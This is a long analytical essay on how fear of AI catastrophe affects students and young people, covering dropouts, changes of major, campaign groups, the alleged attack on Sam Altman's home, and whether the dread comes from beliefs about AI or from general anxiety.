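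Hassan is the clearest case of a student who became fearful through the movement, but his case doesn't show that campus groups cause dread. Penn had no functioning group when he arrived, and he read the forums and forecasts on his own while trying to build one.

Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey in which people working on catastrophic risks named university groups as an influence on their careers more often than anything else. This is good evidence that groups change what some students do. But the survey covered people who had ended up in the field, so it can't show how many other students attended, disagreed and forgot about it, or how many left frightened.

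So groups both attract students who already take the danger seriously and persuade some who don't. It would be fairly easy to check whether they also leave students more or less distressed. Kairos already surveys participants before and after its programmes, and could add a few questions about sleep, intrusive thoughts and hope for the future. Harvard's group could ask the applicants it turns away the same questions.

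## Does fear of catastrophe change what students study or whether they stay?

The prospect of an AI catastrophe has led a few students to leave university and others to avoid demanding courses or design their own degrees. The evidence is a handful of cases, most from forum posts, and one graduate's rough count of students in Boston who left. Much larger surveys have found students changing subject because of AI, but those surveys are about jobs rather than catastrophe.

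### Alice Blair

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and later dropped out. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes in August 2025. Landymore reports in *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* that Blair expects human extinction in "a large majority of the scenarios", given how companies are pursuing AGI. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and had no plans to go back.

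Fear was probably not her only reason for leaving. She had hoped to meet people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe, and was apparently disappointed. A student who shared her forecast but had like-minded friends there might have stayed.

Her decision led to steady work, and in spring 2026 Blair was still writing newsletters on AI safety. Her posts on LessWrong include one about a demonstration for congressional staff and several on utilitarian philosophy. Fear hasn't stopped her from working, though her posts aren't enough to tell how she feels. If she had stayed and finished in four years, she would graduate in 2027, so the date she worried about hasn't arrived yet.

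Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in the university's AI safety club, sympathised with students who leave, but his argument concerned their careers rather than the risk of AI killing people. He told Forbes that AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. If so, he said, every year at college is "one year subtracted from your short career".

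Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told Forbes that AGI within five years was "extremely unlikely" and that extinction was far-fetched. Landymore added that progress seemed to be hitting a wall, but results such as the Navier–Stokes solution make that look much less plausible. Marcus could still be right about extinction even if he is wrong about the pace, because fast progress in mathematics doesn't show that extinction is likely.

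### Is there an exodus?

Hooper claims in *The MIT and Harvard Exodus* that a "quiet revolution" is under way in the two universities' dropout statistics. The published figures show no sign of one. According to MIT's *Common Data Set*, 99.0% of the full-time students who entered in the autumn of 2023, the same year as Blair, were still enrolled a year later. Harvard's last four annual reports each give a first-year retention rate of 98%, according to College Transitions' *Harvard University Inside the Numbers*. MIT's *Enrollment Statistics* list 4,561 undergraduates in October 2025, 26 more than a year earlier.

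These figures would show a large number of students leaving, but not a small number. One percent of a Harvard class is about 16 people, so several could leave for fear of AI without changing the rounded percentage. The retention rates also cover only the first year, so they don't count students who leave later. All the figures predate the alarm of September 2026.

The most direct estimate comes from *College life with short AGI timelines*, a LessWrong post by a recent Harvard graduate. The graduate writes that around 10 students in Boston had dropped out or taken leave because of AGI over the previous three years. The number was slowly rising, and the graduate expected many more.

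That is few compared with the number of students who leave for other reasons. Harvard College's *How to take a leave of absence* says that an average of 235 students take leave each year. At MIT, about 130 students a year withdrew and about 100 won readmission, according to its *Review of the Undergraduate Withdrawal and Readmission Practices* (2016). If MIT's number is still similar, about 365 students a year leave the two universities, at least for a time. Ten in three years, or a little over three a year, would be about 1% of that total. The graduate may have missed some cases, and some of the ten may have attended other universities in Boston. But even if the true number were ten times as high, more than nine in ten students who left would have had other reasons.

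The graduate also says more than 100 Boston students are considering work on AI safety. Leaving school therefore seems to be the exception, even among students who take the danger this seriously.

"Because of AGI" is also a loose description. It could cover a student who is terrified, one who has found a good job in AI safety, and one who wants to join an AI start-up before the boom ends. Fox Morone's *Harvard Dropouts Pursue Startups* describes Harvard students who leave to found companies. At the time, the college had 682 students on leave for all sorts of reasons, some since the 1970s.

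Official categories don't separate these motives. MIT's review counted about 45 voluntary withdrawals a year, for reasons such as internships and family circumstances, and about 55 medical ones. A student who left for a job in AI safety would presumably be in the first group, and one whose dread had made her too ill to study would be in the second, but neither total would show that AI was a factor. Across the United States, stress and cost push students to consider leaving, according to Gallup (2026).

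### The class of 2028

Other students have set out their reasoning before deciding. In *How do I plan my life*, Kuperman (2025), a computer science student due to graduate in 2028, asked the Effective Altruism Forum for advice in February 2025. The forecasting site Manifold gave a 48% chance of AGI before 2028. Another site, Metaculus, had a median date of 2030, and he couldn't finish a doctorate before 2031. He was "highly considering" dropping out, or at least changing subject.

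Kuperman worried that he was already worse at coding than ChatGPT and that too many computer science graduates would be competing for too few jobs, but he didn't mention dying. He also wanted to do good. He had thought he could probably still help with malaria and climate change decades later, which left time for an education, but he might soon lose his chance to influence AI. He doubted that he could become a "genius AI researcher" and wondered about giving money to charities instead.

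One reply strongly advised almost everyone against dropping out without an excellent alternative. Its writer, a doctoral student, suspected that degrees might become more valuable as AI improves. Employers often give applicants a test task, but if everyone can do it well with a chatbot, the results no longer separate good applicants from bad ones. This argument is plausible for the next few years, but it depends on employers still wanting to hire people.

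David Mathers, another forum member, objected to one of the forecasts. The Metaculus question would count a system as AGI if it passed four tests, one of which involved assembling a complicated model car. He argued that a system could do that and still be unable to replace a middle manager or a plumber. Kuperman agreed that the Metaculus question was unclear, but thought Manifold's definition was much clearer. In any case, he wanted to know what to do with his time before such a system existed.

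### How the choice depends on the forecast

Knowing when AGI will arrive wouldn't settle the matter for a student like Kuperman. He would also need to know what it would do.

If AGI kills everyone within a few years, students won't live to benefit from a degree or anything else that takes longer than that. Leaving makes sense only if the student has a better use for the years that remain. For Blair, that was trying to prevent the catastrophe. Someone with no prospect of doing that might travel, see more of her family, or stay at university because she enjoys it. A Canadian graduate who commented on the Boston post, and who had a "pretty high p(doom)", worked on AI safety as a student and also took an introductory Japanese course for fun.

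Jurković's argument applies if AGI leaves people alive but ends most careers. Suppose full automation comes in 2031, at the far end of his forecast. A student who started in 2025 and graduated in 2029 would have two years of work, while one who never enrolled would have six. But the second student has to find a job that doesn't require a degree. If the work she wants does require one, skipping university gives her no years in that work.

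If AGI arrives late, students who dropped out may spend decades explaining why they don't have a degree. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is 2050, and if that is right, a student who graduated in 2030 would have twenty years to work before AGI arrived.

A student can't know which of these will happen, so the sensible approach is to weigh them by their probability. A first-year student did this in *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, a LessWrong post that compares rushing into AI safety research with staying at university to build foundations. The student assigned each choice some invented "units of impact":

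| Choice | If timelines are short | If timelines are medium |
|---|---|---|
| Rush into AI safety research | 5 | 2 |
| Stay and build foundations | 0 | 50 |

If short and medium timelines are equally likely, rushing is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5 units, and staying is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 50 = 25. Staying is the better choice unless the student is very sure that timelines are short. If *p* is the probability of short timelines, the two choices are worth the same when 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 50(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 48/53, or about 91%. According to the post, anyone that confident about something so uncertain should be worried by their confidence.

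The student admits that the numbers are made up, and the answer depends heavily on the 50. That value means that, with medium timelines, someone who finishes university does 25 times as much good as someone who rushes. Replacing it with 10 would make the advantage only fivefold and lower the break-even point to 8/13, or about 62%. Plenty of people on LessWrong are at least that confident of short timelines.

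The same method can include a chance that AI kills everyone whatever the student does. Both choices are worth nothing if that happens, so including this chance lowers their totals in the same proportion and can't change which is larger. Certainty that everyone will die is therefore no reason to rush into safety work. A catastrophe counts in favour of rushing when it is near and one more person could help to prevent it.

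This calculation leaves out the student's own life, including whether she would enjoy the work. One commenter, who works with analytical people at different career stages, made a similar complaint, saying that in their experience those who achieved most had felt drawn to their field and hadn't chosen it by calculation. The commenter also thought that work that comes naturally helps prevent burnout.

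Technical talent may matter less than Kuperman feared. Qureshi introduces an interview with Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, who describes three AI timelines, from a couple of years to a few decades, and what each implies for a career. Todd's main message is that almost anyone can help, even without a technical background.

### Staying, but studying less

Fear of AI can change a student's education long before the student leaves, and retention figures don't capture this. The Harvard graduate arrived at university expecting AGI in about 20 years. By the final year the estimate had fallen to three years, though it later rose to five. The graduate stopped taking time-consuming courses unless they were obviously useful, like linear algebra, and spent the time on AI safety research and part-time work instead.

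The graduate reasoned that a hard course uses up a much larger share of a short career. If a person can do 1,000 hours of demanding thinking a year, a 150-hour course takes up 1.5% of a ten-year career but less than 0.4% of a 40-year one. The graduate ruled out degrees in computer science and statistics because of their compulsory courses and designed a new one through a Harvard scheme for special subjects, which freed an estimated several hundred hours.

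The graduate later regretted skipping some of the more advanced statistics, which would have been useful at work. The regret was mild, but this graduate had found a job in the field. A student who makes the same choices and then needs an ordinary job would probably regret much more.

In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, written after one year at university, a student in Atlanta estimates putting in about 65% of full effort in the first semester and 40% in the second, as organising and AI safety took over from coursework. The student planned to take roughly one class the next semester, or 15% of full effort. The student was still enrolled, so retention statistics would not capture this decline.

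The student's main reasons for leaving are a belief in short AI timelines, the quality of the teaching, confidence in already being able to do the work, and the difficulty of fitting exams around several projects. The reasons for staying are being only a year into the degree and perhaps not yet being mature enough to contribute much. The student calls the belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled" and wants to think hard about it before deciding, so it is not yet a considered belief about risk, though it has already affected a year of study. One commenter suggested an easier subject, which would free up time and still provide a degree if AI took longer than expected.

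It is hard to say how much distress lies behind these choices. The first-year student who did the sum wrote of planning for a world that might not exist in five years, but "not in a doomer sense", and was surprised not to be losing their mind. The Harvard graduate remembers discussing whether to carry iodine in case AGI led to nuclear war, and then which dining halls had mice. The graduate found it "sanity-preserving" to have friends who took AGI seriously, and to remember that compulsory classes were useful because failing them would have helped nobody. Both writers sound strained at times, but they could still plan.

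### Why so many students are changing subject

Far more students change their major because of AI than the cases above suggest. For *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 American college students aged 18 to 59 online in October 2025. Among those taking a bachelor's degree, 42% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing their major because of AI, and 13% had already changed. Among those taking shorter associate degrees, the figures were 56% and 19%.

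None of these percentages measures fear of extinction. *AI has students rethinking their majors*, by Zhang and Johnson, reproduces the question, which asked about changing subject "because of the impact AI might have". It named neither jobs nor catastrophe, so a student who expected to die could have said yes. But Gallup, like Zhang and Johnson, treats the answers as being about the job market, and that is by far the most likely reading. Fear of unemployment is an obvious reason to leave a subject that AI does well, whereas a student who expects everyone to be dead by 2030 gains nothing by changing subject unless the new one might help prevent it.

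AI also draws some people into college. Among the bachelor's students, 14% said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling, and 12% cited concern about its effect on the job market.

The other widely quoted figure is even less related to extinction. Axios' *The big college major rethink* reports a survey of 2,000 American students by Superhuman, formerly Grammarly, which found that 22% had changed their major or concentration because of concerns about the job market. Those concerns may or may not have involved AI, though 69% of the students worried that AI would make it harder to find a job.

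Both students Axios interviewed were thinking about work. Burton Baecker, at the University of California, Davis, noticed that AI could do much of his accounting coursework and added finance to his degree. Sammy White, who studies dramatic writing at New York University, calls AI's growth "a looming thing". Since it may affect every career, he decided he might as well study what he loves. A student who feared extinction could reason the same way and keep their major, so the fear would not show up in a survey about changing majors.

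### Before university

Some people consider AGI when deciding whether and where to study. In *Are there any alignment research community/group/event nearby?*, a final-year high school student who wanted to work on AI alignment asked the Effective Altruism Forum about universities. The student worried that Harvard was less flexible about courses than MIT and too far from the San Francisco Bay Area, where the field seemed to be centred. A reply recommended Harvard's AI safety group as probably the best in the country. For this student, concern about AI was a reason to apply to a demanding university and to care which one.

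In *Question about my academic situation*, a 21-year-old Swede who has finished school is unsure whether to start a degree in autumn 2026. The writer hopes to do as much good as possible "before AGI comes" and expects to learn between 2028 and 2032 whether it is coming soon. A three-year degree would end in 2029, so the writer might complete much of it before knowing whether it was worth starting.

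Friends of people who expect superintelligence soon often keep their plans. *Reflections on AI Timelines* describes many of the writer's friends, in their second and third years of college, who still seem to want to become lawyers, which will take them another five or six years. The writer notes that superintelligence might exist by then if the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is right, and finds it sad that they are working towards goals they may never reach.

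### Who can afford to leave?

Hooper argues more convincingly that "preparing for doomsday is a luxury". He says a student who drops out to work on AI safety needs something to fall back on, such as family support, connections to investors or the prestige of having got into MIT. Most students need the degree to earn a living.

The cases partly support his view. The Harvard graduate would probably have left by the third year, but was an international student and needed a degree to stay in the United States. The Canadian commenter finished a computer science degree partly because leaving would have been hard to explain to a family who didn't believe in the danger, and has since been living on savings and applying for fellowships. A dropout from a little-known college would probably find it even harder to get into AI safety.

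People inside the movement take some account of this when giving advice. When friends asked whether they should leave, the Harvard graduate replied, "Drop out to do what?" The graduate enthusiastically encouraged those with a full-time job in AI safety to leave, but was more hesitant about those who planned to study alone and look for work, because a student can keep applying for jobs without leaving a gap in their CV. This advice protects people from the worst outcome, but it also means that those who leave will mostly be people employers already want.

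The risk of leaving also depends on whether the university will readmit the student. Harvard lets undergraduates pause their studies indefinitely and return to finish. MIT was stricter at the time of its 2016 review. It readmitted 65% to 75% of students applying to return for the first time, while most comparable universities readmitted nearly everyone. The review found that some students who should have taken time off stayed because they feared MIT wouldn't let them return, and it recommended a simpler leave of up to two years.

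## What do frightened young people do about it outside their studies?

Most young people who think AI might end humanity seem to carry on much as before. Some avoid the news, some join campaigns or protest, and prosecutors accuse one, Daniel Moreno-Gama, of trying to kill the head of OpenAI. The polls about extinction didn't ask people what they had done about it, so it's hard to tell how common each response is. News reports cover the violent case in far more detail than the ordinary responses.

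### Carrying on and looking away

Most voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely did not put AI among their most important issues, and they are unlikely to campaign about it. The college students who still plan to become lawyers, although superintelligence might arrive before they qualify, are probably more typical than protesters.

Students who carry on as normal may have different reasons, which their classmates couldn't easily tell apart. Some may not really believe the forecast. Others may believe it but see nothing useful to do, or may have decided that a degree and friends are worth having however long the world lasts.

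Some people avoid the news because they are frightened. The Tangle essayist put the phone away to ease a tight throat, whereas the content writer kept reading and got worse. A break does an ordinary student very little harm, since reading a week of headlines about AI wouldn't help her prevent a catastrophe. But people who avoid the subject are unlikely to post about it, so forums mostly show how people who can't stop reading about it are coping.

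### Joining a campaign

Encode, one of the best-known youth-led groups in AI policy, began as a campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15. The group later co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill meant to prevent AI catastrophes, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A teenager could join out of concern about biased software, extinction or both, so membership figures wouldn't show how many members fear extinction.

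PauseAI is more directly concerned with extinction. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in May 2023, and its first protest was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has many local chapters. A separate organisation, PauseAI US, was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress in April 2026. It is unclear how many of the organisations' members are teenagers or students.

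Stop AI is willing to break the law, and police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had been involved in PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. Kirchner was 27 in November 2025 and Reichstadter is 45, so even the more radical campaigners aren't all young.

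The protests are small. In February 2026 hundreds of people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The Next Web's *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026) calls the march one of the largest anti-AI demonstrations to date. Even if all the marchers had been students afraid of extinction, they would have been a tiny fraction of London's students.

Opposition to data centres is much larger. At least 142 groups in 24 American states are organising against them, and local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025. The Annenberg survey found that young adults are especially likely to oppose a data centre near their homes. But they also worry about the environment and household bills, so a young person who protests against AI may not be thinking about extinction.

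### Booing at graduation

The most visible student protests in 2026 were probably about work. In May, graduates booed when commencement speakers praised AI or even mentioned it. *A record number of 18-year-olds are set to graduate* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two cases. At the University of Central Florida, the real estate executive Gloria Caulfield told arts and humanities graduates that AI was "the next industrial revolution". At the University of Arizona, graduates booed Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, even though he tried to acknowledge their fears about machines, vanishing jobs, the climate and broken politics.

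Lichtenberg attributes the booing to the economy graduates were entering, with its high housing costs, student debt and shortage of entry-level jobs. He cites a Stanford study which found that, since late 2022, employers had been hiring fewer young people into the occupations most exposed to automation. The economy is the most likely explanation, particularly for arts graduates who had just heard that a machine would transform their world. But the booing alone doesn't show people's reasons, and some graduates may have feared something worse than unemployment, while others may have joined in because their friends did.

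There is no count of how many ceremonies this happened at, or how many graduates sat quietly or clapped. The walkout by about three dozen students on the psychologist Jonathan Haidt at New York University is sometimes included in the same story but doesn't belong there. The student government had objected to his views on diversity programmes and other political subjects.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

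Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Authorities say the same man went to OpenAI's headquarters less than an hour later and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb who worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college (Rodriguez, 2026, *Attorney says suspect in attack on OpenAI CEO's home*).

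*Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) describes a suspect whose alleged motive was fear of human extinction rather than of job losses. He was reportedly carrying a document about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction". Authorities say the document also threatened Altman and advocated killing other AI executives. The San Francisco District Attorney alleges that he travelled from Texas with a list of targets.

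In January, when he was 19, Moreno-Gama had described how he came to his beliefs in an interview for a podcast about AI, later released as The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026). He was in his second year of high school when ChatGPT came out, and at first he thought it was wonderful because he could use it to cheat. He became curious about how it worked and started watching YouTube videos of Yudkowsky and others. He hoped Yudkowsky was wrong, but thought Yudkowsky's critics never answered his main arguments. He talked about the subject so much that his mother suggested he join an organisation, and in 2024 he joined PauseAI's Discord server.

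Up to this point, the frightened teenager had done roughly what Blashki or a PauseAI volunteer might advise. In the interview he called for regulation and perhaps a cap on new data centres, and said people must exhaust peaceful means before thinking about violence. Asked whether any means would be justified if the industry kept going, he said, "no comment". He said that killing Altman would not be wise, because one person wouldn't make much difference.

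Moreno-Gama had already shown signs of thinking about violence. Before the interview, he had messaged one of the podcast's reporters privately that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to Longview Investigations, the newsletter of the podcast's producers. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with murdering a health insurance executive in 2024. Moreno-Gama told the interviewer that he had only meant to be provocative.

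He pleaded not guilty on May 5 to two counts of attempted murder and nine other state charges, which together carry from 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal charges over a firearm and explosives. On July 8 a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. He had not been convicted of anything at that point, the latest stage reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

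It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, and thought she might be a co-conspirator. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and she may have known nothing about any attack.

### The accused's mental health

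In April, Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, said that he was autistic and had been in a mental health crisis. His parents said he had recently developed mental health problems and had never harmed anyone. At the May hearing, Newsday reported, Ward said Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, and the judge granted her request for a mental health evaluation. By July she was saying that he had been in acute psychosis, a severe loss of contact with reality, during the alleged attack, and that he was receiving treatment.

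The court also heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which suspends a prosecution while the defendant is treated. The defence wasn't seeking diversion at the time. Autism is a separate matter, since it is a developmental condition, not a psychosis, and an autism diagnosis doesn't explain an attack.

Others saw Moreno-Gama as more deliberate. The acting head of the FBI in San Francisco called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", and the podcast's interviewer had thought him "earnest, cogent" in January. Neither account rules out psychosis. People with psychosis can make plans, and the condition, which often first appears in the late teens or early twenties, can develop within the ten weeks or so between the interview and the attack. But a defence lawyer has reason to emphasise illness and prosecutors to emphasise planning, so neither side's description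 can replace the clinical evidence.

### Does doom talk lead to violence?

The technology investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, calls the attack the predictable result of an ideology that wealthy donors funded and newspapers amplified. He argues that a young man who is told that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that killing one of them is self-defence. Weiss-Blatt, the critic of the movement's funding, similarly told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people who are looking for a purpose, even if nobody calls for violence.

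Tan describes Moreno-Gama as a PauseAI member who held six "community roles". PauseAI says in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. He posted 34 messages on its public Discord server in about two years, none with an explicit call to violence, and moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. The accounts may differ partly because a "role" on Discord can be just a label on a user's account, and many servers let people choose their own. Six such labels would show that he was interested in the group, but not that he held six positions in it.

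Campaigners answer that they forbid violence and give frightened people something lawful to do. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would still exist but would be alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made much the same argument after the attack. The argument is consistent with the experience of the volunteer whose anxiety eased after they started a local group.

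The Moreno-Gama case is a weak test of whether real involvement in a peaceful movement restrains people, because he had access to one for two years but apparently never did more than post messages. Stop AI says he asked on its forum, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", and stopped posting when the answer was yes. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also meant that nobody there had another chance to talk him out of it.

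Kirchner was much more involved, and his case is awkward for both sides. In 2025 he allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. The group expelled him and he disappeared. Callers then told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff to shelter in place. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026. Years of organised activism hadn't kept him committed to nonviolence. But Stop AI's members alerted OpenAI and the police, which they couldn't have done if he had kept his thoughts to himself.

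The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that several Silicon Valley figures accused critics of AI of inspiring political violence. If warnings of extinction are to blame, AI companies share the blame. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Hours after the attack, he wrote that fear of AI was justified but asked people to calm their rhetoric.

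One case can't settle the dispute, because almost everyone who hears these warnings does nothing violent. If 45% of the roughly 50 million Americans aged 18 to 29 thought AI would probably destroy humanity, as in the October 2025 poll, that is more than 20 million people, of whom at most a handful have attacked anyone over it. The belief alone clearly doesn't make someone violent. Doom talk might still have tripled the risk, but we can't tell from a single attack whether it did. We also can't know whether Moreno-Gama, if he was psychotic, would have fixated on another subject had he never seen a video about AI.

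Some of the violence that Tan cites may have had nothing to do with fear of extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired into an Indianapolis councilman's home and left a note reading "No Data Centers", after the city approved a data center in his district. In *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist, told Duffy that it is "not unusual" for movements to produce a radical flank. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing campaigners for regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks that ignoring their concerns could breed resentment and, at the margins, violence.

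Tan's best point is his complaint that Yudkowsky, whom he quotes as saying an attack on a data centre wouldn't be effective, gives a strategic objection to violence instead of a moral one. Yudkowsky strongly condemned the attack on Altman's home, so it would be unfair to suggest that he approves of such attacks. But in January, Moreno-Gama's objection to killing Altman was also that it wouldn't work, and someone with only that reason may change his mind when he thinks of a plan that might. Campaigners who speak to frightened 19-year-olds could easily give them both the moral and the strategic reasons.

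## Does the dread follow from beliefs about AI or from general anxiety?

Moreno-Gama might have fixated on something else if not AI, and a milder form of that doubt applies to every young person who dreads AI. A student may lie awake thinking about superintelligence because she believes it will kill her. But she may also worry about most things, or think the whole future looks grim for many reasons besides AI. Several studies have compared fear of AI with general anxiety or depression, but hardly any included questions about extinction, so they give only a rough answer.

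### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that beliefs about AI cause the distress. A student hears the argument for catastrophe, finds it convincing, and reacts as people usually do to news that they may soon die. If this is right, most distressed students will expect a catastrophe, particularly a near one. Calm people who come to expect one will become distressed, and anyone who gets good evidence that the danger is small will feel better.

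The belief explanation is plausible, since people don't need an anxious temperament to be upset by a cancer diagnosis. It also fits the content writer, who began to fear for her life after hearing Hinton. The best evidence that concern can come before distress is from research on climate change. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes a New Zealand study in which people who were more concerned about the climate became more distressed over the following year than their earlier distress would predict. This order gives some support to the belief explanation but doesn't settle the question, because concern is already partly a feeling, and pessimism about other things could have produced both the concern and the later distress.

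Alternatively, general anxiety may make catastrophe seem likely. Anxious people tend to expect the worst when an outcome is uncertain, and informed estimates of the chance of extinction from AI range from below 1% to above 50%. If anxiety is the cause, most distressed students will score highly on anxiety questionnaires that don't mention AI, and they will have had similar fears about other subjects. If AI were proved safe, they would feel relieved for a while and then start worrying about something else.

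One trait that could work this way is intolerance of uncertainty, or difficulty coping with anything unclear or unpredictable. *Self-Concept Clarity and AI Anxiety in Graduate Students* calls it a risk factor for generalised anxiety disorder and suggests that it may worsen anxiety about AI. The psychiatric review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* also lists it among factors that may reinforce fear for human survival. The content writer fits this explanation too, because she had worked herself up over worst-case scenarios before. Her story can support both explanations because nobody knows how she would have reacted to Hinton if she had been a calmer person.

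A bleak outlook on everything may also produce both the belief and the distress. A student who thinks that the climate is collapsing, that war is coming and that she will never afford a home may find it easy to believe that AI will cause a catastrophe too, and she may be miserable whatever she thinks about AI. If so, people who dread AI will also expect other disasters, and among equally gloomy students, those who expect an AI catastrophe will be hardly more distressed than those who don't.

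### The "existential mood"

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, calls an outlook of this kind an "existential mood", a public mood that arises from what people assume about whether human extinction is possible, how probable it is, whether it could happen soon and what might cause it.

Torres argues that for nearly all of Western history, almost everyone assumed humanity was indestructible. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought people would disappear from the earth and later return. Christians expected humanity to survive the end of the world. This confidence weakened in the 19th century as Christianity declined. In the early 1850s, physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and concluded that the earth would one day become uninhabitable. By 1903, Bertrand Russell was lamenting that everything people had achieved would end up beneath "the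 debris of a universe in ruins".

According to Torres, the thought of the solar system's death cast a shadow over the lives of Russell's readers, even though they would not live to see it. A catastrophe that might come within ten years could presumably trouble people more. But a student today could also pick up the mood from films, news and friends without ever assessing an argument about AI. Torres's title comes from a political scientist who, when asked in about 2017 how he was doing, replied that every day felt like a funeral. He probably wasn't thinking of chatbots, since ChatGPT came out about five years later.

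Torres's evidence comes largely from poets, philosophers and scientists who wrote about extinction, and they may have been much gloomier than most people of their time. The idea also overlaps with the belief explanation, because a mood made of shared answers to questions about extinction consists partly of beliefs. The two explanations differ over whether a student has examined those answers or merely absorbed them.

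Surveys show that gloom about humanity's future was common among young people before they had much reason to think about AI. Ritchie's *Young people feel like they have no future due to climate change* describes a 2021 study in which Caroline Hickman and colleagues questioned 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 56% said climate change made them think that "humanity is doomed", and three quarters said the future was frightening.

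Some people who say in a poll that AI will end the world probably expected it to end anyway. In a survey led by the psychologist Matthew Billet, nearly a third of 1,409 American adults believed the world would end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. His team recruited from several religious groups, so the share in the whole population may differ.

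Billet's team also randomly assigned each participant to read about one of five categories of global risk, including economic trouble, nuclear war and technological dangers such as unregulated AI. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who felt the end was near judged these threats more severe and supported more extreme action against them. This is what the bleak-outlook explanation predicts. The pattern remained after the team allowed for neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, so it wasn't simply the result of an anxious personality. But the researchers measured how severe people thought a risk was, which isn't the same as how much it upset them.

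Billet told the German broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a part to play in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress others. This counts against the simplest version of the belief explanation, in which expecting the end is enough to cause distress. Students who fear extinction by AI don't expect a utopia to follow, but some have found a part to play in preventing extinction.

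Research on young people's other fears gives the bleak-outlook explanation some further support. *Envisioning the Future in Times of Global Uncertainty*, a study of university students, examined climate anxiety, fear of war and financial worries alongside a general dread of one's own future. It suggests that the separate fears may merge into a single negative view of the future. In *Current global crises and youth mental health in Germany*, children and young people who were more anxious about the future because of world crises in autumn 2025 were also more likely to have symptoms of anxiety and depression. Each extra point on the scale of crisis-related anxiety went with 3.4 times the odds of anxiety symptoms and 2.4 times the odds of depressive symptoms. These fears explained only a modest part of the differences in symptoms between young people, and the survey can't show whether the fears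 or the symptoms came first.

In the October 2025 poll, people aged 30 to 64 were more pessimistic about AI than young people were. If general gloom were the main cause of young people's fear of AI, one might expect them to be the most pessimistic age group. The poll is only weak evidence against that explanation, because pollsters didn't ask the same people about AI, war and the climate and then compare their answers.

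### An invented example

Ordinary polls can't settle whether the dread follows from beliefs about AI or from general anxiety, as an example with invented numbers shows. Imagine 1,000 students, of whom 500 expect an AI catastrophe, 200 are highly anxious in general and 60 are distressed about AI. Suppose first that anxious students are no more likely than others to expect a catastrophe.

| Invented figures | If belief drives distress | If anxiety drives distress |
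|---|---|---|
| Distressed students who expect a catastrophe | 54 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Distressed students who are highly anxious | 12 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
| Share distressed among the 500 who expect a catastrophe | 10.8% | 6% |
| Share distressed among the 500 who don't | 1.2% | 6% |
| Share distressed among the 200 highly anxious students | 6% | 24% |
| Share distressed among the other 800 | 6% | 1.5% |

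At both universities, half of students expect a catastrophe, a fifth are highly anxious, and 6% are distressed about AI, so a newspaper would report the same story about each. But at one, students who expect a catastrophe are nine times as likely to be distressed as their classmates, while at the other they are equally likely to be. If belief drives the distress, an accurate account of the risk might help a good deal, provided the risk is lower than students think. If anxiety drives it, treating the anxiety should help more, whatever the risk is.

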